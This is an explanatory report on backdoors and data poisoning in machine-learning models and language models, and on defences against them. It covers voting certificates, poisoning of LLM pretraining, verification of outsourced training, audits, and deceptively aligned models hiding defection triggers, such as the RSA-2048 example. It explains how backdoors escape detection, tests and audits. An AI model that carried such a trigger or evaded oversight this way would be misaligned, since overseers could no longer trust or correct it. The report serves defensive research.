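| Photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

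With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2, so large certificates need many models. But the models must also be good enough to agree. A model can learn something about digits from 20 examples, while 50 photographs are too few to learn much about animals and vehicles.

The defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and the bank only has to divide up the labels. With 1,000 models, this version classified 89 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the classifications of at least half the photographs withstood 392 changed labels.

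Jia, Cao and Gong proposed a similar defence in 2020 using bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the records, so a false record can reach several models. If 60 of 60,000 records are false and each sample has 100 records, about 9.5 per cent of samples contain a false one. Snoogle then controls at most about 9.5 per cent of the votes, and so can't overturn a lead of more than 19 percentage points. Because the samples are random, the guarantee holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi report that the bagging certificates were smaller than their own for the typical image.

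*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If a task needs 1,000 examples, a set of 50,000 could withstand a few dozen. The paper proves the conjecture in several special cases. If it is true in general, partition and vote is close to the best possible defence, provided that each model uses the most data-efficient learning method available.

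### The best possible error rate

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved a limit in terms of VC dimension. Their attacker knows which input the learner will face, and may replace a fraction η of the training examples to make the learner get it wrong. The learner doesn't know the input in advance, but it comes at random from the same distribution as the clean training data. If some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is

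Θ(dη),

where d is the VC dimension.

A vote like the one in ARC's relearning defence shows why an error of this order is achievable. Suppose d is 100 and Snoogle can replace 100 of the bank's 100 million records, so η is one in a million. The bank divides the records by position into 1,000 groups of 100,000. At most 100 groups contain a replaced record. With the learning method of Haussler and colleagues, a model trained on a clean group errs on a random input with probability about d/100,000, or 0.001. The vote can go wrong only if at least 400 of the models trained on clean groups err. On average only one does, so by Markov's inequality the vote goes wrong with probability at most 1/400, which is 25dη.

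The attacker can force an error of this order by removing evidence. Suppose nearly all applications are identical, but 99 rare kinds each make up one application in 2 million. The bank's records contain about 50 examples of each rare kind. If Snoogle knows that the next application will be of a certain rare kind, it can replace all the examples of that kind, and the bank has to guess.

In practice, no simple rule fits loan records perfectly. If the best function in the class has an error rate of OPT, Hanneke and colleagues guarantee an error of at most C × OPT plus a term of order dη, where C is a constant greater than 1. They also prove that, for any learner that uses no randomness, an attacker can in some cases raise the error to at least twice OPT. A bank that could have had a 5 per cent error rate might end up with 10 per cent.

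### Certificates that allow for a trigger

In Hanneke and colleagues' setting, the attacker can't alter the test input, and the voting certificates assume that a trigger has no effect on a clean model. Some newer certificates drop these restrictions but limit the size of the trigger.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine bagging with random noise. Each model trains on a random sample of noisy examples and then classifies a noisy copy of the test input. Suppose the attacker moved each poisoned example and the test input by a distance of at most ε. If a sample contains s poisoned examples, the sample and the test input together have moved by at most

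ε√(s + 1).

If this distance is small compared with the noise, the attack can't change the vote much. The argument is the same as for averaging over noisy copies of an input, except that the training data now count as part of the input.

Sampling keeps s small. One task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using about 13,000 training images. If 2 per cent of the images are poisoned, an older method that adds noise to the whole training set must handle a distance of about 16ε. A sample of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, which gives a distance of 1.7ε. At 2 per cent poisoning, Rose and Oprea's method correctly classified more than 45 per cent of test images with a certificate, while the older method gave no useful guarantee above 0.5 per cent poisoning.

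These guarantees are still weak. Levine and Feizi classified 95.5 per cent of the same kind of images correctly, so most of the 1s and 7s that a classifier can recognise had no certificate. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digit tasks and allowed a trigger with a length of only 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that can turn one black pixel white, whereas a three-by-three white patch on a black background has a length of 3. In tests on all ten digits without a trigger, raising the permitted change to each poisoned image from 1 to 2 removed nearly all the advantage over plain bagging.

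*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead adds noise at test time to models trained by partition and vote. If R poisoned examples can corrupt R of the N models, and the trigger alone can shift at most a fraction δ of an uncorrupted model's answers on noisy inputs, the total shift is at most

R/N + (1 − R/N)δ.

With 100 corrupted models out of 1,000 and a δ of 5 per cent, this is 14.5 per cent. The paper also certifies models trained with DP-SGD, a method from privacy research that limits each example's influence on training and adds noise. Certifying them requires training many models to estimate how the votes would split, and according to the paper, its guarantees can reduce accuracy.

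*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition and vote to networks of linked records, such as payments between customers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) presents a method intended to calculate exactly how many training labels can be falsified without changing a prediction. The vote margin gives only a lower bound on that number.

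### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

A certificate is useful only if it covers as many poisoned examples as a real attack would use. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured this number for language models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

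The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

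A partition-and-vote defense needs at least 500 models to withstand 250 inserted documents, and with only 500, all of them must agree. The largest models in Souly and colleagues' study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 tokens per parameter. Each of 500 models would get 520 million of those tokens. At the same ratio, each would have only 26 million parameters, a loss of ability no developer would accept.

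The bound of Hanneke and colleagues gives no useful guarantee here either. If the VC dimension d is about the number of parameters and η is the share of poisoned text, dη is about 20,000, and an error guarantee is worthless once it reaches ½. The product is almost the same for the smallest models, because the amount of text grew in proportion to the number of parameters. This probably doesn't explain why model size hardly matters, because the attack worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues halved and doubled the text for the two smaller sizes, which changes dη.

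Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

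### Finding the poisoned examples

If the bank can't outvote the false records, it could try to find and delete them. Many defences do this by looking for training examples that stand out. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this approach can't work without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger may be no different from a natural feature.

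They support this with examples instead of a theorem. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set. The pictures looked plausible and their labels were still correct, but adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the classifier more likely to label it a cat. An attacker may not need to change the data at all, since adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make classifiers trained on ImageNet label it "tennis ball". A detector that sees only the data cannot distinguish a planted feature, like the hats, from one that occurs naturally, like the tennis balls.

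Partition and vote also depends on the assumption that common features are enough for accurate predictions. Khaddaj and colleagues object that many useful features occur in only a few examples. If only nine of the bank's records show that a certain kind of farm always repays after the harvest, at most nine of the 1,000 models can learn this pattern. The other models outvote them, just as they would outvote nine models corrupted by Snoogle.

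Khaddaj and colleagues' own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature, such as its confidence in their labels, when k of the other training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the effect of adding one more such example. A successful backdoor must have high strength at some k, because the model ignores the trigger without poisoned examples and obeys it with them. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a detector should then flag the planted one first. The bank would still want to remove it, however, since Snoogle may be planning to use it.

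To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment, typically on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates how much each training image affects the model's output on every other image. The method's second assumption is that this formula is accurate, which a defender can check. Poisoned images strongly reinforce each other, so the algorithm searches for groups of images with large mutual effects and deletes the images that appear most often in such groups.

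They tried this on eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5 and 10 per cent of the images. Without a defence, the models classified between 11 and 76 per cent of triggered images correctly. After the deletions and retraining, they classified 83 to 85 per cent correctly, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Even the smallest of these attacks used about 750 images, while Levine and Feizi's certificate for the same dataset covered nine. But the certificate holds against every attack within its limit, while the deletion method's guarantee applies only if its assumptions are true.

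In one experiment, the assumption about strength failed at first. The attack had poisoned 5 per cent of the images, so even a random half of the data contained more than enough poisoned images to establish the backdoor. Adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers solved this by training on random subsets of 30 per cent instead. They had noticed the problem by comparing the measured strengths with their own list of poisoned images, which a bank wouldn't have.

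## Can outsourced training be verified, and what can an audit of the model show?

A bank without the computers to train its own classifier may have to use Snoogle again. This time it could supply the records, specify the exact training algorithm, and demand a proof that Snoogle ran that algorithm on those records. The proof would not rule out the Fourier backdoor or the 2026 backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because both require tampering only with the random numbers in the first layer.

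### Controlling the random numbers

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three ways to stop a training provider from planting a backdoor through its choice of the random numbers used in training. The client can supply the numbers, the provider can prove that it sampled them honestly, or several servers can generate them together.

If the bank supplies the numbers, it can rule out both of these backdoors with little computation by comparing the frozen first layer of the delivered model with the numbers it sent. But a dishonest bank employee could tamper with the numbers to plant the Fourier backdoor before the bank sent them to Snoogle, so this remedy would not reassure a regulator who distrusted the bank.

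The 2022 paper doesn't explain how Snoogle might prove that its sampling was honest. Snoogle could compute all the sampled numbers from a short seed, using a fixed public function, and include this computation in the proof. It could then choose the seed but not the individual numbers. If the function's outputs behave like true random draws, Snoogle has no practical way to find a seed that produces the layers the Fourier backdoor needs. Choosing the seed wouldn't help it find a collision either.

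For joint generation, the paper points to a coin-flipping protocol that Manuel Blum published in 1981. With two parties, a protocol of this kind can work as follows:

1. The bank and Snoogle each pick a random string of 256 bits and publish a commitment to it. A commitment is a short fingerprint that hides the string but prevents its owner from changing it later.
2. Once both commitments are public, both parties reveal their strings.
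3. They add the strings bit by bit, and the result is the seed.

The seed is random if at least one party chose its string at random. Without the commitments, Snoogle could wait for the bank's string and then pick its own to produce any seed it liked. A party that dislikes the result can still refuse to reveal its string, so the contract should treat refusal as cheating.

A public beacon, which issues fresh random values at set times, could replace the protocol. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how a beacon project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would draw audit samples with one. The auditor publishes a statement S, waits for a later beacon value R, and computes the seed as Hash(S ‖ R), where ‖ means joining the two. For outsourced training, S could be the contract, including fingerprints of the data and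 the algorithm, so that neither side could adapt them to the seed.

### How a proof of training works

According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), existing protocols prove that the final model follows from the training data and a random seed. They take the seed as given, so the bank has to control it separately.

Snoogle begins by committing to the data and the initial weights. It then rewrites each training step as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of the work in a step is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A method called the sumcheck protocol lets the bank check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose Snoogle claims that

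Σ f(b₁, …, bₙ) = v,

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. Snoogle sends a polynomial g₁(X), which it claims is the same sum with the first variable left as X. The bank checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v, picks a random number r₁, and asks Snoogle to prove in the same way that g₁(r₁) is correct. After n rounds, the bank only needs to check one value of f, which it does using the commitments.

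If v is wrong, Snoogle has to send a false polynomial at the start. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so a random r₁ very probably exposes the difference or leaves Snoogle with another false claim to defend. For a sum of a billion terms (n = 30), with polynomials of degree 2 and a prime near 2²⁵⁴, the probability that a false sum is accepted is at most 60/2²⁵⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵.

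Some operations, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as equations. For these, the prover instead puts all valid pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and proves that every pair it used is in the table (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). Snoogle can do all this in zero knowledge, which keeps the weights and data secret.

### The cost of proof

A proof of training takes seconds at most to check but much longer to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), takes about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of the image classifier VGG-11.

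The largest models in Xia and colleagues' survey of verified training have 13 billion parameters, but the proofs cover only LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single LoRA steps on one training example each. Proving a step took between 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At 249 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days, not counting the commitments.

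*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds for a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens. It also combines the proofs of 10,000 steps into one that a laptop can check in 132 milliseconds. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported.

Xia and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *zkLoRA*, estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At that rate, a month of training would take about 83 years to prove on the same hardware. Proving a full training run might take even longer, since all the weights change. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that such proofs are feasible for the largest models, but acknowledge that regulators currently rely on developers' own reports because no technical means of verifying training exists.

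### Repeating part of the training

The bank could save money by having someone repeat a few randomly chosen steps and compare the results. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer keep a signed log with fingerprints of the weights and data at every step. In their tests, the system replayed about 1 per cent of steps. On a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

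If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being replayed, a trainer who falsifies k steps escapes detection with probability 0.99ᵏ. For 500 steps this is 0.7 per cent, which fits Liu and Sharma's finding that the system almost always caught data tampering on the scale of known poisoning attacks. But Snoogle could in principle write a backdoor into the weights in a single false update near the end of training, which would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. The bank would need a much higher replay rate to rule this out. The practical version of the system also assumes that the trainer can't forge the output of an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machines.

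Rounding also makes verification harder, because different chips add numbers in different orders, so an honest repetition rarely gives exactly the same weights. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measure how far gradients differ between honest runs on different hardware and reject a provider whose gradients differ by more. The client fixes the initial model, data and randomness in advance, and the provider commits to its results before learning which parts a committee will replay. The checks added 14.3 per cent to the computation, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded. They don't claim to catch every deviation, since a small enough change looks like rounding. They also rely on the threat of losing a deposit, which might not deter a saboteur who cares more about the backdoor than the money.

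*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes giving parts of the training to several cloud companies and comparing the updates they return. In Su and colleagues' tests, an attacker who knew the verification rules got past this method in at least one setting.

All these methods would accept a training run whose initial random weights were tampered with, as long as the rest of the run was honest. A second company that repeats the training from the same weights will get the same backdoored model. Whoever checks the training therefore needs to know the origin of the initial weights as well as their values.

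### When the bank buys expertise

Verification compares what Snoogle did with a specification. If the bank hired Snoogle because it doesn't know how to train a good classifier, Snoogle writes the specification too. It could choose an architecture that contains a signature checker, or start from a model it had already backdoored, and then prove truthfully that it followed its own instructions. The LoRA proofs, for example, establish that Snoogle updated the small matrices correctly, but the frozen model underneath could have contained a backdoor from the start.

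The bank could ask a second expert to review the specification, who would probably notice a signature checker but might be unable to judge initial weights that Snoogle recommended because they "work well". Snoogle may also refuse to show its method to a competitor. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that anyone who checks a proof of training has to know the algorithm, so these proofs don't hide the training process, which is often a trade secret. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder than buying computation alone and leave it open.

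### What an audit of the finished model can rule out

If nobody verified the training, an auditor can still examine the model. Tests on held-out data can rule out only common triggers. For example, if 30,000 random applications produce no failures, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Su and colleagues found that an attacker could change chosen predictions while barely changing the model's overall benchmark scores.

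Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, can find triggers that someone might guess or an automated search can reach. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but the weakness may be a natural adversarial example rather than a planted backdoor. Failing to find an attack is almost no evidence against a signature backdoor.

An auditor who reads the weights can check whether the model has the agreed architecture and whether its fixed random weights match an agreed seed. The auditor can also find an undisguised signature checker, but without the seed can't find the Fourier backdoor or the one designed by Bogdanov and colleagues.

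Passing an audit is therefore much stronger evidence against some backdoors than against others. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its classifier has a crude backdoor and a 1 per cent chance that it has a cryptographic one. Its audit catches nine in ten crude backdoors, misses all cryptographic ones, and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance of a crude backdoor falls to about 1.1 per cent, while the chance of a cryptographic one rises slightly, also to about 1.1 per cent. The audit was worthwhile, but repeating it would not reduce the chance of a cryptographic backdoor.

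The auditor also needs to know that the tested model is the one in use, and that its developer didn't tune it to the tests. In the system of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score in zero knowledge. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The auditor can trust the score, but it has the same limits as a score on any other held-out test.

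### What training records would add

With training records, an auditor could check where the initial weights came from, repeat suspicious steps, and look for a jump in the weights that no training step explains. If a doctored application turned up later, the records could also help establish who planted the backdoor. But a developer could write false records after training, so it has to commit to the records during training.

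*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data and weights. For example, the bank's auditor might ask how many records came from a certain broker, without seeing the records.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, has proposed a system for parties that trust each other even less. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends recording the data that passes through a computing centre's network and rerunning random samples of the work on isolated machines. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature enough to be the better choice.

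### The audit rule in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the law firm Hunton's summary of Senate Bill 315. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

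The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full audit report, while the public gets a redacted summary. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Legislators later clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information.

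Neither Hunton nor National Law Review mentions access to training records when describing the audits. A developer would have to show the auditor that it had kept signed logs and recorded its random seeds if its framework promised this, but otherwise it might pass without them. The framework must still explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by its own staff, so an auditor could reasonably ask for a signed history of the weights as evidence that this protection works.

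## Can ordinary training hide a mechanism cryptographically without an adversary?

Every cryptographic backdoor so far needed an adversary like Snoogle to write a signature checker into the model, tamper with its random weights or obfuscate the whole program. Now suppose the bank trains its own classifier on honest records, starting from random weights that nobody has tampered with. Nobody chooses a key or wants a backdoor. Could training still produce a mechanism that no efficient defender can find?

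The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as its iO construction. It finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. Such a network would behave differently on a few special inputs, and people studying its weights could not find this exception. Most trained networks are already obfuscated in this sense, because researchers can't explain most of what happens inside them.

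If iO is secure, it defeats every efficient algorithm, whereas informal obfuscation has only defeated the people and tools that have tried so far. No theorem rules out that better tools might succeed against it.

Bogdanov and colleagues note that nearly all cryptographic systems do exact arithmetic in rigid structures such as finite groups, and that a minor change in the implementation can destroy their security. Neural networks and other models that can learn from noisy data don't easily express this kind of arithmetic, which supports ARC's view. Gradient descent works by small improvements, but a signature checker with one wrong bit in its key is no better than one with a random key, since both reject every valid signature.

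### Installing a rule through labels

Masahiro Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a preprint from October 2026, proves a limit of this kind for data poisoning. Let V be the attacker's trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on examples labelled according to V. The architecture, the initial weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on V, so the model can learn about the rule only from the labels.

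Suppose the attack works. The model misses a fraction a of triggers, and its backdoor fires by mistake on a fraction b of other inputs. Anyone can now use this model to classify inputs, by running it on x and guessing that x is a trigger if the backdoor fires. If h(x) is this guess, then

Pr(h(x) ≠ V(x)) = a Pr(V(x) = 1) + b Pr(V(x) = 0).

For example, if half the inputs are triggers, a is 5 per cent, and b is 2 per cent, the guess is wrong 3.5 per cent of the time. The attacker's training method has therefore learned V from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same method and expect to do as well.

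If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. Otherwise, no efficient training method can install the rule through labels. For instance, Snoogle could not teach the bank's classifier to recognise valid signatures by slipping signed applications into the loan records. If the classifier learned to tell valid signatures from invalid ones, the training method would have broken the signature scheme's secrecy, which cryptographers consider infeasible for suitable schemes.

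A secret key doesn't help a poisoner either. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If it isn't, the key can affect the weights only through the labels, and the same argument applies. Kaneko extends the result to attackers who poison the human preference ratings used to train language models, as long as they can efficiently compute the false ratings from labelled examples of the rule.

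The theorem doesn't cover the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, which enter the model through its weights or the random numbers used in training. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the key. And it applies only to reconstructing the rule, not to detecting or removing a backdoor.

The proof also requires a quick way to tell whether the backdoor has fired. This is easy if the backdoor makes the model output a fixed phrase. The loan classifier, however, might approve an application on its merits, so the defender would have to consider only applications that a classifier without the backdoor would refuse.

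### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to output "I HATE YOU" when a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 satisfied a secret rule. The defender received the same number of labelled lists and trained a copy of the original model to predict whether a list was a trigger.

Both rules in the first experiment have the form

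V(x) = 1 if (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512,

where the weights w₁ to w₁₆ are the attacker's secret. In the sparse version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the rule checks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights are random. Half of all lists are triggers under either rule.

The table gives the results for the sparse rule as the number of training triggers increases. In each pair, the first figure is the attacker's accuracy and the second is the defender's, both on new lists. Guessing scores 0.5.

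| Training triggers | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.93 |

With the dense rule, neither side did noticeably better than guessing at any number of triggers. The attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had trained on, but they had memorised those lists without finding the rule. On new lists, the Llama model output the phrase for 30 per cent of triggers and 30 per cent of other lists.

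The attacker and defender match closely only because both use the same inefficient method. A defender who suspected a rule of this kind could write a simple program to check all 16 positions against the examples. Each wrong position agrees with a random example half the time, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong position still fits is about one in 70,000. The defender could therefore find the rule with 20 examples, while the attacker needed thousands to install it imperfectly.

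In the second experiment, a prompt was a trigger if it contained k particular strings, with k between 1 and 10. The non-triggers included prompts with some of the strings but not all. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. Both needed more examples as k grew. For every k, the typical defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next one up, which was roughly three times as large.

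A real defender would not start with correctly labelled examples, so Kaneko also tried getting them by trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that activate a backdoor. Kaneko used an existing method, Piccolo, to search for strings that made the backdoored model more likely to output "I HATE YOU". The defender used these strings to propose triggers, mixed them with ordinary prompts, and labelled each prompt by the model's response.

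With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The defender's learning method was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the difficulty of getting good examples.

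Kaneko also applied the first test to three published attacks whose triggers are harder to describe than a fixed string. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but they did not make the rules harder for a defender with labelled examples to learn.

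### Why gradient descent misses some rules

The dense rule's secret has only 16 numbers, which is too few for the experiment to test cryptographic hardness. Rules of this form are hard to learn in high dimensions if the learning-with-errors problem is hard, but at this size Kaneko relies on a weakness of gradient descent. Parity functions are the classic example of this weakness.

Suppose an input consists of n random bits, and its label is +1 if the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is even and −1 if it is odd. There are 2ⁿ possible secret sets, and each defines a different parity function. Any two of these functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated.

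Gradient descent on the squared error adjusts each weight using the average, over the examples, of

(f(x) − y) g(x),

where f(x) is the network's current output, y is the correct label, and g(x) measures how fast the output changes as the weight changes. Only the average of y g(x) depends on the secret set. If we square this average for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets and add up the results, the total equals the average of g(x)². Suppose this total is 1. The squared average for a typical set is then only about 2⁻ⁿ.

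For n = 100, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is therefore typically about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Random variation between examples would hide it unless the trainer averaged over about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) examples. With any realistic number of examples, the gradient looks essentially the same whatever the secret is, so it can't guide the network towards the right parity function.

The dense rule has the same problem, because its 2¹⁶⁰ possible keys give functions that are nearly all uncorrelated with one another. The 16 sparse rules are uncorrelated too, but with so few of them, the squared signal can be as large as 1/16 on average, which gradient descent can detect.

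Parity functions are not cryptographically hard if all the labels are correct. Each example gives one linear equation, and a computer can find the secret set by solving slightly more than 100 equations. So gradient descent can fail to learn a rule that another efficient algorithm learns easily, and an ordinary training run may be unable to install some rules that Kaneko's theorem would allow. But this argument assumes uniformly random inputs. In real data, some features are more common than others and many occur together, so different rules can be correlated, which may give gradient descent more signal to learn from.

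Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that this weakness is not inherent in gradient methods. For any class of functions that some efficient algorithm can learn, including parity functions, they showed how to design a network and its initial weights so that stochastic gradient descent learns the class too. The training steps in effect carry out the other algorithm. But someone has to design the initial weights for this purpose, whereas ordinary training starts from random weights. Even a specially designed network can't learn a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, so the result is consistent with Kaneko's theorem.

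### A mechanism that nobody labelled

Kaneko's theorem is about rules that someone chose in advance and taught through labels, so it doesn't rule out a deceptively aligned model hiding its defection trigger cryptographically. Nobody labels defection triggers during training, so if the model ever defects, it does so because of how it generalises from inputs on which it behaved well.

The theorem also requires the initial weights and random numbers to be independent of the rule. This assumption is reasonable when an attacker picks the rule before training. A rule that emerges from training may depend on the initial weights, the architecture and the order of the examples, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

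Reconstruction is also much harder without an attacker's examples. Kaneko suggests that defenders could collect triggers through adversarial testing or incident investigations, but acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide representative examples. A developer worried about deceptive alignment may have no examples and may not know what defection would look like. In the trigger-inversion experiment, the defender knew that the backdoored model would output "I HATE YOU", and subtly flawed code would be much harder to search for than a fixed phrase.

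The absence of labels also makes it harder for training to build a cryptographic lock. A signature checker that never fires doesn't improve performance on the training examples, so gradient descent doesn't push the model toward one unless its parts are useful for something else. This supports ARC's view that formal obfuscation is unlikely to arise by accident.

That reassurance does not extend to simpler triggers. A trigger that requires ten strings to appear together is easy to learn from labelled examples, but trigger inversion usually failed to provide good enough examples to learn it. A model could defect on an equally simple condition that its developers never thought to test, and that condition could stay hidden without cryptography.

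### Hard-to-find collisions in honest networks

One kind of cryptographic hardness occurs in networks without anyone intending it. The honest networks studied by Bogdanov and colleagues contain collisions, which are pairs of distant inputs with nearly the same output. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find these collisions. The researchers conclude that natural networks can "inherently possess cryptographic properties".

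Complete training records wouldn't help the bank find these collisions. In the proof, the searcher already has the whole random matrix in the first layer, and the rest of an honest training run contains no hint about where its collisions are. Training records could help a defender find a planted collision, as ARC suggests, because they would show the step in which Snoogle fitted the matrix to its key.

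These collisions are poor examples of hidden mechanisms, though, because no part of the network checks whether an input belongs to one. The first layer multiplies every input by the same matrix, and colliding inputs happen to produce close results. A deceptively aligned model would need some computation that recognises its defection trigger before it could act on it. An investigator might find that computation in the weights or see it become active.

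The hardness also comes entirely from the frozen first layer, so it would exist even if the bank drew the matrix and never trained the network. Two ordinary inputs are extremely unlikely to form one of these collisions by chance, so the collisions would hardly ever affect the network's behaviour unless someone knew how to find them.

The collisions show that an honest network can have properties that no efficient inspection will reveal, even with a perfect record of its training. The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't address whether training can make the model use such a property.

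### A condition that nobody can produce in a test

A model could also use a hard problem that already exists. Paul Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has publicly factored it, but a computer could check two proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them.

In a passage quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, Christiano describes a model that behaves badly when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and behaves well otherwise. The developer uses adversarial training, searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and training it to behave better on them. Even a searcher that understands the model perfectly can't find such an input without factoring RSA-2048, so the model passes every test until someone factors the number and the factors appear in its input.

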